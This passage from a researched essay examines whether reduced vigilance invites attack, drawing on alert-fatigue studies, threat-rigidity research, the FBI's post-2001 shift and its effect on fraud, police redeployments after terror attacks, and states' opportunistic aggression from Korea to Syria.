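*October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) reports another explanation from Roni Numa, a reserve general assigned to investigate the failures, who believes that reliance on technology produced the intelligence disaster. Much about the night is still uncertain because Israel has had no independent state inquiry like Agranat's. Critics of the government fear that evidence is disappearing and memories are becoming confused, according to Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026). On 25 November 2026 a newly elected parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create a commission. The bill must pass three more votes, and the commission would then have a year to publish an interim report, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance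 October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026).

### Alert fatigue

Corporate security teams face far more false alarms than any general does. Software alerts them to unusual activity on their networks, such as a login from an unexpected country, and an analyst has to decide whether it matters. The effect of too many alerts is usually called "alert fatigue". Vectra AI, a company that sells detection software, surveyed 2,000 analysts for its *State of Threat Detection* (2023). Teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false. These figures are the analysts' own estimates, and Vectra has an interest in making rival tools look bad.

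Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022). Most of the "false" alarms the practitioners complained about had correctly detected the behaviour they were designed to detect, but that behaviour had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual program. An intruder who behaves like an administrator can therefore hide among these alerts without disabling anything. At Pearl Harbor, the radar also worked correctly, but the Army lieutenant who received the report assumed that the planes were American.

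One experiment suggests that frequent false alarms impair analysts less than the word "fatigue" implies. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023), Lucas Layman and William Roden had participants sort simulated intrusion alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms did not miss significantly more real intrusions, but its precision, the share of alarms it called real that actually were, was 47% lower.

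That fall could occur without any decline in judgement, simply because a smaller share of the alarms were real. Suppose analysts in both groups recognise 80% of real intrusions and wrongly accept 30% of harmless events. If half the alarms are real, 73% of those they accept will be real, but if only 14% are real, the figure drops to 30%.

The group with more false alarms was also 40% slower. Slow participants in a laboratory still finish their work, but at a company that already leaves two-thirds of its alerts unread, slower analysts leave even more unread. Those alerts may include an intrusion the analysts would have recognised.

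## How organisations narrow their attention under threat: research since 1981

An organisation can miss an attack even if it has plenty of analysts and few false alarms, because people handle information differently under threat. The best-known account of this change is *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, in which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that people and organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on familiar routines. They called this threat rigidity.

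### From threat to habit

In this theory, a threat is a danger to somebody's vital interests, such as bankruptcy or military defeat. People respond by consulting fewer sources and considering fewer explanations, while senior managers take over decisions they used to delegate. Both changes push the organisation towards the response it has practised most. That response may well reduce a familiar danger, but it fails against a new one, and the threat grows, which can make the organisation even more rigid.

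*Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) describes how the commanders of an army company in Iraq mistook a large ambush for a small hit-and-run attack and ordered their reaction force to drive straight into it. They made conflicting reports fit their first impression and turned down help from the battalion because they wanted to stay in control.

Staw and colleagues thought that individuals, groups and whole organisations respond to threat in the same way. A frightened person notices less and does what comes most easily. Members of a threatened group rally behind their leader and play down dissent, provided they blame an outside enemy and expect to win. Staw and colleagues predicted that members would instead argue more and obey less if they blamed the group itself or expected to lose. In a threatened organisation, managers centralise authority and rely on standard procedures.

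Staw and two colleagues collected no new data. For individuals they relied mainly on stress experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, for groups on research into cohesion and conformity, and for organisations on studies of crises and cutbacks. Definitions of "threat" and "control" varied across these studies, and the researchers admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. The weakest part of the argument is the step from individuals to organisations. Unlike a frightened person, an intelligence agency has many departments, and most of them can go on reading their usual reports while the director is preoccupied.

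Later writers often treated rigidity as a fault. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that the original theory did not, since a well-practised response is often the right one. It would be dangerous, for example, for a fire crew to try a new method at every fire.

### Narrowed attention in individuals

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook reviewed experiments on emotion and concluded that the more aroused people are, the fewer cues they use. At first this can help, because they stop noticing cues that are irrelevant to the task. As arousal increases, they also miss cues that matter. A driver in heavy rain may stop hearing the radio, which is harmless, and then stop checking the mirrors.

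Gershon Weltman and colleagues tested this in 1971 by putting novices in a pressure chamber and letting them believe they were on a simulated dive to 60 feet, though the pressure never changed. The novices did as well as a comparison group on a visual task in front of them but detected fewer lights at the edge of their vision.

People can also miss things because they are busy, even when they are not afraid. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes made by one of two basketball teams in a short video in which a person in a black gorilla suit walked across the screen. Of the viewers following the team in black, 58% noticed the gorilla, compared with 27% of those following the team in white. The unexpected object was easier to miss when it looked unlike what people were watching for.

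Experts can also miss conspicuous things they aren't looking for. In a study published in 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it. The gorilla was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and ignoring irrelevant shapes usually helps radiologists work faster. A security officer has a harder problem, because nobody can say in advance which details are irrelevant.

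### An experiment with a false threat

Kamphuis, a psychologist at the Dutch research institute TNO, tested the theory on teams of three, who planned the evacuation of a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, one handled logistics and the third led. They received messages about snipers, snow, broken vehicles and family news, and had to work out which ones affected the route.

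Thirteen teams worked normally. Another 13 sat in a climate chamber, believing the study was about performance at high altitude. A physician warned them that the oxygen might drop to the level found at 6,000 metres and that they might get headaches, vomit or faint. The oxygen never dropped, so any difference in their work came from the threat alone.

The threatened teams opened fewer of the less obvious messages that mattered to the plan. The difference was 0.72 standard deviations, usually considered a medium to large effect. Their leaders kept tighter control (1.17) and their members discussed the plan less (1.05). The largest difference was in errors (2.06). If errors follow a bell curve, the average threatened team made more than about 98% of unthreatened teams did.

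Some of these results are fragile because there were so few teams. The difference in opened messages is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes that threat could not have made the teams more attentive. The evidence on leadership came from questionnaires. The evidence on errors is more convincing, because Kamphuis counted them in the finished plans and the difference was large.

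The volunteers felt threatened by something in the room while they worked on a task about rebels and roads. The experiment is unusually relevant to hostile action because they were worrying about one danger while trying to keep track of another. But nobody was trying to deceive them, and they were civilians with no experience of such planning.

A second experiment used 174 Dutch officer cadets in 58 teams. Some teams first received training in who knew what and how to combine their knowledge. Threat made only the teams without this training worse at coordinating and at monitoring one another's work. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a paper on the design of emergency systems, similarly argues that organisations can reduce rigidity by borrowing methods from airline crews, who train to speak up and share tasks in a crisis. Preparation can therefore weaken the tendency to narrow under threat,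 at least over an hour or so in a laboratory.

### What later tests found

Threat rigidity is a popular theory, but Martins (2017), in *Threat Rigidity*, found few direct tests of it, with mixed results. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of work and criticised researchers for often citing the theory without keeping to its assumptions. They called for clearer answers about which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

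The claim about control has held up only in part. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports an experiment with 40 teams, each consisting of a leader, an expert and a member with no power. Teams were more likely to name the expert as their most influential member if the expert was competent, while the leader was more likely to dominate if the expert was incompetent. Influence may therefore concentrate in a few people without moving to the top, and this can help if those people understand the problem.

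Evidence from companies is also mixed. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, used a natural experiment and found that firms in danger of losing knowledge could become more rigid in their research and development. But Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied all firms in the carburettor industry over twenty years and found that those threatened by a new technology had a "last gasp" burst of innovation.

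Two older theories predict such boldness. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people often gamble to avoid a loss. Many would rather take a 50% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $500 for certain. In Richard Cyert and James March's theory of the firm, from 1963, managers who miss a target search for new solutions. Together, the theories imply that threatened decision makers will take more risks and search more widely.

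### When threats make organisations bolder

In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) found only six earlier studies that showed how performing below target affected a firm's willingness to take risks. Four found more risk-taking and two found less. To explain the disagreement, Audia and Greve proposed that managers focus on either the target or the point at which the firm would fail, whichever is closer.

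Suppose two firms both want a profit of 10 but earn only 5. The small firm would fail if its profit fell to 3, while the large one has more reserves and would fail only at −20. The small firm's managers avoid risk because the firm is closer to failure than to its target, whereas the large firm's managers take risks to reach the target because it is closer than failure.

Audia and Greve tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, measuring risk by factory expansion. Poor performance made small firms expand less, but it either had no effect on large firms or made them expand more. The pattern mostly fits their explanation, although the sample is small and all the firms were big enough to be listed on a stock exchange.

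In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) predicted that managers would turn inward when threatened with losing control, but act on the outside world when threatened with a likely loss. They found the predicted effects, but Martins considers the test ambiguous, partly because it inferred threats from events outside the firms and did not measure how managers perceived them.

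Companies can also respond to a threat boldly and rigidly at once. In 2005 Clark Gilbert distinguished rigidity in how a company invests from rigidity in its working routines (summarised in ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*). He argued that a company that sees a change as a threat finds the money to respond but holds on to its routines even more firmly. A security service could similarly get a much larger budget and hire thousands of new staff, but have them all look for a repeat of the last attack.

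Spare resources, training, and a threat that leaves people some control all seem to make rigidity less likely. *Strengthening or Restricting?*, a study of companies during the COVID-19 pandemic, adds that stress encourages search only if it is not too extreme. However, most of this research measures what companies did, whereas vigilance depends first on what people notice. A board can take the risk of building a new factory while reading fewer reports than before. Evidence of risk-taking therefore counts less against narrowed attention than it first appears to.

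### How many issues leaders can handle

Leaders may neglect a second threat even if they are calm, well trained and open to dissent, because their time is limited. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued that a government can work on many issues at once by giving them to separate agencies and committees, but that its top leaders have to take them up a few at a time. A problem that an agency cannot settle by itself must therefore wait for the leaders' attention.

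Simple arithmetic shows why a modest crisis can cause a long delay. Suppose that eight issues a week reach a small group of leaders at random, and that the group can settle ten a week on average. In the standard model of a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 weeks.

If a crisis takes up 15% of the leaders' time, they can settle 8.5 issues a week, and the average delay rises to 1 / (8.5 − 8) = 2 weeks, four times as long as before. If the crisis takes up 20%, the backlog keeps growing. Real leaders deal with the most urgent issues first instead of working through them in order, so the delay falls on matters that do not yet look urgent, including many early warnings.

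Evidence from several countries fits the idea that government agendas have limited room. Will Jennings and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive Agendas*, compared the agendas of governments in Europe and the United States since the Second World War. When the economy, defence or foreign affairs took up more of an agenda, governments spread their remaining attention over fewer subjects. But an official agenda shows only what leaders chose to promote in public, so it may omit a terrorist plot that a prime minister reads about every morning.

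*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, offers better evidence that an unrelated event can change what a government does. It covers about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The victims' needs did not depend on the Olympics, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. However, Eisensee and Strömberg attribute the effect to news coverage, and secret warnings reach leaders without it.

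### Which second threat is easiest to miss

If people under threat concentrate on what they already fear, they should become better at detecting another attack of the same kind, but most likely to miss a different kind of attack in a place nobody has told them to watch. General Short's garrison in Hawaii, for instance, was guarding its aircraft against saboteurs when Japanese bombers attacked.

Suppose a government fears missile strikes. Radar crews are on extra shifts, and an unknown aircraft near the coast will get an immediate response. Meanwhile, an engineer at a regional water company notices that someone has changed the chemical settings at a treatment plant. The warning has to reach someone who can connect it with a hostile state, and that person is probably working on missiles. The engineer is as alert as ever, but the government is less vigilant in interpreting the warning and responding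 to it.

An attacker would also need to know what the defenders were neglecting. Governments often reveal this, since a public alert shows which danger they have in mind. But an alert can also make people suspicious in general, so the engineer might report the settings sooner. The gorilla studies and Kamphuis's experiment make the prediction plausible, but none of them included an enemy who chose when to act. Testing it requires cases in which an organisation concentrated on one danger and someone measured what happened to its work on the others.

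## Police, investigators and regulators moved to one threat after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI concentrated on terrorism, and government auditors measured what happened to its other work. Economists then tested whether crime increased where agents had left. Others studied streets where a bombing or an alert had brought in extra police. These studies provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than the wars of 1956 and 1973, because most compare places that lost or gained agents or police with similar places that didn't.

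### What the FBI stopped doing

Between the budget years 2000 and 2004, the FBI formally moved 1,143 agent positions away from drugs, violent crime, fraud and other ordinary crime, mostly to terrorism. The figure comes from *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The number of agents actually working on ordinary crime fell by almost twice that many, from 6,664 to 4,474, a drop of a third. The FBI had planned for 5,753. Field offices had orders to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed, so they took more agents off ordinary crime as leads came in.

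The FBI opened 45% fewer criminal cases in 2004 than in 2000, but it referred only 27% fewer to federal prosecutors. The average agent therefore opened fewer cases and referred slightly more of them. This is consistent with agents mostly giving up minor or weak cases, and some field offices did set a minimum loss below which they would not investigate a fraud. The drop in new cases probably exaggerates how much protection the public lost against serious crime.

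FBI managers also tried to cut work that other agencies covered. Drug work lost about 550 positions, more than 80% of the agents the FBI had permanently moved at that point, according to GAO, the congressional auditor. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004) explains that the FBI chose drug work partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) already led on it. But the DEA's own referrals rose by only 2%, and drug referrals from all agencies fell by 10%.

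After 2001, the FBI cut the number of agents working on frauds of under $100,000 against financial institutions from 111 to 20, and the auditors found that no other agency had substantially filled the gap. Local police often lacked the expertise or legal authority to investigate these frauds. An FBI official in Los Angeles admitted that his office could not get to some fraud cases it could have prosecuted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Shift Crimps White-Collar Crime Probes*. Over the same years, the FBI put more agents on corporate fraud, its top priority in financial crime.

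Few state and local police agencies reported harm from the FBI's shift in priorities. Auditors surveyed 3,514 agencies and received 1,265 responses. Only 9% said the shift had harmed their work on white-collar crime, and 5% or 6% said so for drugs, organised crime and violent crime. But a police department that has never investigated bank fraud is unlikely to notice that the FBI has stopped investigating it, and officials raised more concerns in interviews than in the survey.

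### Did fraud increase?

The FBI's own case counts cannot be used to tell whether crime rose, because fewer investigators will open fewer cases even if crime is rising. *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement* (Nguyen, 2021) instead compares parts of the country. After the attacks, FBI offices in areas with larger Muslim populations tended to turn more of their effort to counterterrorism, and Nguyen used this variation to separate the effect of the shift from nationwide changes in fraud.

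Nguyen used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. If fraud rose by 20 cases where the FBI shifted heavily to terrorism and by 5 where it hardly shifted, she would attribute the extra 15 to the shift. She found that offices that moved more of their attention to terrorism had a significantly larger fall in white-collar referrals. The areas they covered also had larger increases in wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions.

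The method assumes that fraud would have followed the same path in both groups of areas without the attacks. That is open to doubt, because large cities tend to have both more Muslims and more banks, and the technology crash was hurting investors at the same time. Still, referrals fell and fraud rose in the same places, as expected if the missing agents were the cause.

Unlike most of the historical cases, Nguyen's study provides evidence both that vigilance fell and that offending rose. It does not establish that fraudsters timed their crimes to exploit the reduced vigilance. Some may have read about the FBI's new priorities and decided to commit fraud, while others may have already been stealing and continued for longer because nobody arrested them.

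Reduced oversight can have similar effects without an emergency. In *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance*, Nguyen and Quoc Nguyen studied closures of regional offices of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the American stock market. After the closures, insider trading at nearby companies increased significantly compared with similar companies unaffected by them.

### Distracted shareholders and absent inspectors

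Watchers can also be distracted without being reassigned. Large investors such as pension funds are supposed to monitor the managers of the companies they own, but they hold shares in hundreds of companies. Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2017), in *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions*, looked for moments when something dramatic happened in another part of an investor's portfolio. Suppose two carmakers are doing equally well, but one belongs mainly to funds that also own many banks. If bank shares collapse, that carmaker's owners are busy, although nothing has changed in the car business.

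Companies with distracted shareholders were more likely to announce takeovers of unrelated businesses that destroyed value. Their boards were more likely to grant the chief executive share options at a suspiciously favourable time, and less likely to fire one who performed badly. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #65* plots share returns from six months before a takeover announcement to three years after. Returns ended at nearly −10% when investors were highly distracted and about −4% when they were not.

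The comparison is convincing because the distracting event comes from an unrelated industry. But managers who waste shareholders' money are quite different from a hostile army. Unlike most attackers, they talk to their investors regularly and can tell when the questions stop. The favourable timing of the options is the best sign that somebody was exploiting the distraction, since a careless board would be as likely to pick a bad date as a good one.

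A regulator can also announce that it will be less strict. On 26 March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that it did not expect to penalise companies for missing routine pollution monitoring and reporting if the pandemic was the cause. *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), by Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson, found that air pollution then rose about 12% more in counties with many industrial sites that report toxic releases than in counties with few. The relaxed policy may not explain the whole difference, because the pandemic was also changing traffic and factory output, perhaps differently in industrial counties. Companies also knew about the policy from the EPA's announcement, so they did not have to infer that the agency was distracted.

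An emergency doesn't always pull inspectors away from other work. In *Do Disruptive Climate Events Affect Environmental Regulators' Monitoring?*, Nguyen, Grace Fan and Xi Wu studied EPA regional offices after major hurricanes had struck part of their territory. The offices inspected plants outside the disaster zone more often and for longer, and those plants released fewer toxic chemicals. The researchers think the hurricanes made the inspectors more worried about risk in general. Unlike the FBI's agents, the inspectors could reduce the danger they were worried about by doing their ordinary work, since a storm can cause a disaster at a badly run chemical plant.

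### Guards on the street in Buenos Aires

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the Argentine government put police outside more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions, day and night. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, realised that this deployment could show whether police reduce crime. That had long been hard to measure because cities send more police to areas with more crime, which can make police look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. Here the government had chosen which blocks to guard because of terrorism, regardless of their rate of car theft.

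The study used police records of car thefts on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods from April to December. Thirty-seven blocks contained a protected building. Car theft was a good crime to study because victims reported 87% of thefts, as they needed a police report to claim insurance. The comparison group was blocks more than two blocks from any guard, which averaged 0.108 thefts a month after the guards arrived. Guarded blocks had 0.081 fewer thefts a month than if they had followed the same trend, a fall of 75%. The guards had no measurable effect one or two blocks away over the whole period.

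Thefts did fall one block away in August, the first full month of protection. Di Tella and Schargrodsky suspect that thieves needed time to learn that the guards could not leave their posts. If so, even professional criminals who could watch the street took weeks to work out how far the protection extended.

In Once, one of the three neighbourhoods, more than a third of about 200 officers went on guard duty. The police replaced them with staff from headquarters desks, the communications division and the mounted police, and said they had tried to keep up normal patrols. But in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) argued that patrols elsewhere had probably thinned out and that thieves might have moved to the next street. They matched guarded blocks with unguarded ones that had the same history of theft, separating unguarded blocks within three blocks of a guard from those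 farther away. Theft rose on the nearer blocks relative to the guarded ones, but there was no detectable difference between the guarded blocks and the farther ones.

On that reading, the guards mostly moved crime rather than preventing it. Donohue and his co-authors did not press this interpretation because they thought the data too thin for firm conclusions. A rough count suggests that displacement cannot be the full explanation. In Di Tella and Schargrodsky's data, thefts on guarded blocks fell by about 0.058 per block a month, or roughly two thefts a month across 37 blocks. The rest of the 0.081 difference came from a rise of about 0.023 per block on the comparison blocks, or about ten more thefts a month across some 450 blocks. Two displaced thefts cannot account for ten more, but thinner patrols or a general rise in car theft could. Which one it was matters for judging whether vigilance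 fell, but nobody can separate them without records of where the police were.

### Washington and London on alert

Washington's colour-coded terror alerts offered a cleaner test because they went up and down repeatedly. *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Klick and Tabarrok, 2005) examined 506 days from March 2002 to July 2003. The alert rose to "high" four times, for a total of 65 days. On those days the city's police increased patrols, lengthened shifts and switched on cameras around the National Mall, where Congress and the main monuments stand.

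Washington normally had about 110 crimes a day. On high-alert days it had about seven fewer, a drop of 6.6%, after allowing for the day of the week. In the police district that includes the Mall, crime fell by about 15%, and thefts of and from cars fell by 43%. Violent crime did not change. A shortage of tourists to victimize seems unlikely to explain the decline, because midday metro ridership dropped by less than 3%, and burglary, which tourists seldom suffer, fell too.

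Crime in the other districts fell slightly during the alerts, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance, which suggests that the police did not strip those districts to protect the Mall. They seem to have put more officers on duty by lengthening shifts. Klick and Tabarrok heard unofficially that the department replaced three eight-hour shifts with two twelve-hour shifts. A force of 300 would then have 150 officers on duty at a time instead of 100. Officers can work twelve-hour days for a few weeks but not indefinitely, and the longest of the four alerts lasted a month.

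London had a larger and longer redeployment after suicide bombers killed 52 people on 7 July 2005. Police activity in central London rose by more than 30% for six weeks. *Panic on the streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2011) compared central with outer London and found that crime fell significantly in the centre. The researchers estimated that 10% more policing reduces crime by 3% to 4%, so the deployment would have cut it by roughly a tenth. Crime returned to its earlier level when the extra police left, which is hard to explain if it had fallen only because frightened people stayed at home.

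The studies of Buenos Aires and Washington also imply a reduction of about 3% for every 10% more police. But the researchers in both cities had to guess how many officers were on the street, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Di Tella and Schargrodsky gave a second estimate, based on a different assumption about patrols, that was half as large.

### Where the gap opens

If police reduce crime where they are sent, crime should rise in the places they leave, unless overtime or idle staff fill the gap. Suppose a city has 200 officers in its suburbs and 50 in its centre, and moves 20 from the suburbs to the centre after a bombing. The suburbs lose 10% of their police and the centre gains 40%. If crime falls by 3% for every 10% increase in policing, and rises by the same amount for every 10% cut, it rises by 3% in the suburbs and falls by 12% in the centre. With 1,000 crimes a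 month in the suburbs and 200 in the centre before the move, the suburbs have 30 more and the centre has 24 fewer, a net increase of six. If the centre had started with 400 crimes a month, it would have 48 fewer, and the city's total would fall by 18.

Street crime may have risen in parts of London that police left to guard possible terrorist targets. Donohue and colleagues cite a government study which found that the city's street crime peaked in the month after the attacks of September 2001, when police were guarding these targets. Robberies reportedly rose again when officers redeployed for President George W. Bush's visit in 2003. Neither observation has a comparison group, so both are much weaker evidence than the study of July 2005.

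This helps to reconcile the two groups of studies. An emergency shifts vigilance from some areas to others, and it helps a hostile actor only in the areas that are watched less as a result.

It also matters whether the attacker can change targets. A car thief who sees a policeman can take a car from another street. Someone determined to bomb a particular synagogue has to face the new guards or wait until they leave, and in Buenos Aires the guards were still there almost ten years later. Attackers with many acceptable targets can use nearly any diversion if they find the gap before the defenders close it. The FBI's move was public and lasted for years, so fraudsters had plenty of time to do this, whereas the five days of high alert in September 2002 would have given them almost none.

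All the street studies measure ordinary crime. Terrorist attacks and sabotage are so rare that a similar study of them would need decades of data. Car thieves' behaviour supports the general idea that offenders respond to guards, but a trained saboteur may respond more than a thief because he plans, or less because he is willing to be caught.

### Immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the border with Mexico, and over the following year his administration moved about 25,000 federal agents to immigration enforcement, many times the number the FBI moved after 2001. Bantz (2026) reported in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* that investigations of tax schemes fell by 63% in 2025 and fines related to money laundering by 54%. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in May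 2025 that FBI agents had heard that white-collar cases would have lower priority for at least the rest of the year. It was unclear how many offices this covered.

Staff totals again show only part of the change. The Justice Department's Fraud Section grew to 200 lawyers after a reorganisation in 2025, partly by absorbing prosecutors from a consumer protection branch that the department had dissolved. But the capacity to prosecute fraud in financial markets fell by about a third within the section's enlarged unit for market, government and consumer fraud, according to Law360's *Data Reveals Pivot In Feds Financial Fraud Priorities* (2026). The department also directed FBI support away from some white-collar investigations.

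It is unclear how much of the decline the transfers caused. A government that gives financial crime a lower priority may drop cases even when it has enough agents to pursue them, and a few large cases can distort total fines. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over money laundering, which would make enforcement in almost any following year look lenient.

White-collar prosecutions had also been falling for a long time. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, estimated in *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* (2013) that those recommended by the FBI had dropped by 45% in ten years. The number of agents grew from 11,097 to 13,812 over roughly the same period, so the FBI did not return to its old work once it had more people. By 2021, white-collar prosecutions from all federal agencies had halved in twenty years, according to TRAC's *White-Collar Crime Prosecutions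 for 2021 Continue Long Term Decline* (2021). Any estimate of the effect of the 2025 transfers has to subtract this trend.

The 2025 figures show that investigations of tax fraud dropped by 63%, but not whether tax fraud itself rose, fell or stayed the same. Nguyen's method would suit that question, but it would need data on how many agents each field office lost to immigration work, and a measure of fraud that does not depend on those agents finding it.

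## Whether states attack when a rival is busy elsewhere, 1950 to 2026

Statistics on disputes between states show at best a weak tendency to attack when a rival is busy elsewhere. A government can't exploit a rival's distraction as quickly as a car thief can move to an unguarded street, because it first has to assemble an army. It may also lose a war if it has misjudged the rival. Military planners still worry about opportunistic aggression, an attack on a country or its allies while that country is fighting somewhere else. Syrian rebels overthrew their government in 2024 while its allies were busy, but the Soviet attack that Washington feared in 1950 never came.

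### Korea in 1950

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American leaders assumed that Moscow had backed the invasion and feared that Western Europe might be next. *Opportunistic Aggression in the Past and Lessons for Today* (Costlow, 2025) describes how this fear limited the war in Korea. President Harry Truman did not want to mobilise the whole country, so he could not both reinforce Europe and seek a quick victory in Asia. He chose Europe, which received most of the newly trained units. The Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, opposed bombing Chinese bases because the losses would leave the United States unable to respond in Europe for two years. In December the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, privately urged Truman in Washington to put Europe's defence first.

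The war in Korea therefore raised American vigilance in Europe, although the forces there were still weak. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea and later in Europe, considered NATO's forces of 1952 and 1953 "wholly inadequate" against a sudden Soviet attack. Since no attack came, there is no timing to explain or result to judge. The reinforcements may have deterred Stalin, or he may never have meant to attack. Costlow studied American decisions, which cannot show which explanation is right.

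The concern with Europe may have helped North Korea before the invasion. In a speech in January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson left Korea out of the American "defensive perimeter" in Asia. Costlow thinks the speech may have affected the timing of the invasion, although Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, had already been asking Stalin for permission. Vigilance in Korea was low, but the advantage did not last. American troops were fighting there within two weeks of the invasion, and the war ended with the border close to where it had started.

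Chinese forces were preparing to invade Taiwan when North Korea attacked South Korea. Truman responded two days later by ordering the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, and Beijing postponed its plans. But China also benefited from the American fear of a second war. Nie Rongzhen, the acting chief of staff of its army, reasoned that possible Soviet retaliation would deter the United States from using nuclear weapons against Chinese troops in Korea. According to Costlow, many Chinese leaders shared this belief, and it let them mass their soldiers against better-equipped American units.

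### The Himalayas during the Cuban missile crisis

On 20 October 1962, Chinese troops attacked Indian positions at both ends of the disputed Himalayan border. President John F. Kennedy had learned four days earlier that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he announced a naval blockade of the island two days after the Chinese attack. The dates of China's planning are mostly evidence against opportunism. The political scientist John Garver, who used Chinese accounts of the war, dates Mao Zedong's decision to launch a large attack to early October. The final approval came on the 18th, when Kennedy's discovery was still secret.

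China could have planned its attack around the Cuban missile crisis only if the Soviet Union had told it about the missiles in advance, and there is little evidence of that. China also had its own reasons to attack in October. Indian troops had been setting up posts in disputed territory, the two armies had already clashed that month, and winter would soon close the mountain passes.

The crisis did distract Washington. John Kenneth Galbraith, the American ambassador in Delhi, complained in his diary that he had gone a week in the middle of a war without guidance from home. But India was the country under attack, and its government had failed to prepare because it had believed, since long before the missiles in Cuba were discovered, that China would not respond to the new posts with a major offensive.

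China gained a little from the overlap with the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union wanted Chinese support over Cuba, so in late October it dropped its neutrality and endorsed China's terms for a settlement with India. It returned to neutrality in early November, once the worst of the crisis had passed. China attacked again in mid-November. American weapons were arriving in India and the United States was paying attention, yet the Indian army in the east collapsed. China declared a ceasefire on 21 November. The success of the second offensive suggests that the first did not depend on American distraction either.

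### Syria in 2024

Bashar al-Assad had kept power in Syria's civil war largely because Russia, Iran and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah fought for him. By late 2024 Russia had committed most of its forces to Ukraine, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders. On 27 November rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December, when Assad fled to Russia.

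Assad's allies were still watching the rebels, since Russian aircraft had bombed rebel territory that autumn. But wars elsewhere had left the allies too weak to send enough help in time. The case is therefore mainly an example of weakness rather than reduced vigilance.

The evidence on the Syrian rebels' motive is fairly good. Reuters reported in December 2024 that they had told Turkey about their plan some six months earlier, and that the opposition saw the troubles of Assad's allies as an opportunity. But the offensive began on the day a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah took effect. If the rebels had wanted to attack when Hezbollah was busiest, they would have done so several weeks earlier. They may have cared more about the damage Hezbollah had suffered, or may not have wanted Syrians to think they were helping Israel.

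The timing of the 2024 offensive almost certainly helped the rebels. In 2015 they had also captured much of the north-west and threatened Assad's hold on the country, but Russia sent its air force, Iran and Hezbollah sent more fighters, and the government recovered. The 2015 fighting gives a better idea than usual of what would have happened in 2024 if Assad's allies had been free to help. The comparison is imperfect because by 2024 Assad's soldiers were badly paid and many would not fight. Some might have run away even with Russian air support.

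### Do disputes increase when the United States is at war?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often states exploit a rival's war, because historians seldom write about the occasions when nothing happened. *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (Kim and James, 2016) avoids this problem by counting disputes for almost every country in every year from 1946 to 2000, 7,333 observations in all. Kim and James expected states unhappy with the American-led order to start more disputes while the United States was fighting a war. A dispute could be anything from a threat to a full war, and the target did not have to be the United States.

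They measured each state's satisfaction by comparing its alliances with those of the United States. The score runs from −1 for opposite alliances to +1 for identical ones. In their first model, an American war multiplies the expected number of disputes that a state starts by

exp(−0.042 − 0.579S),

where S is the state's score. For a state at −0.5, the formula gives 28% more disputes during an American war. For a state at +0.5 it gives 28% fewer, and for a state at zero it gives 4% fewer, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. The second coefficient stayed negative, between about −0.46 and −0.68, when Kim and James changed the statistical method and added controls such as economic growth. They concluded that dissatisfied states see an American war as a window of opportunity.

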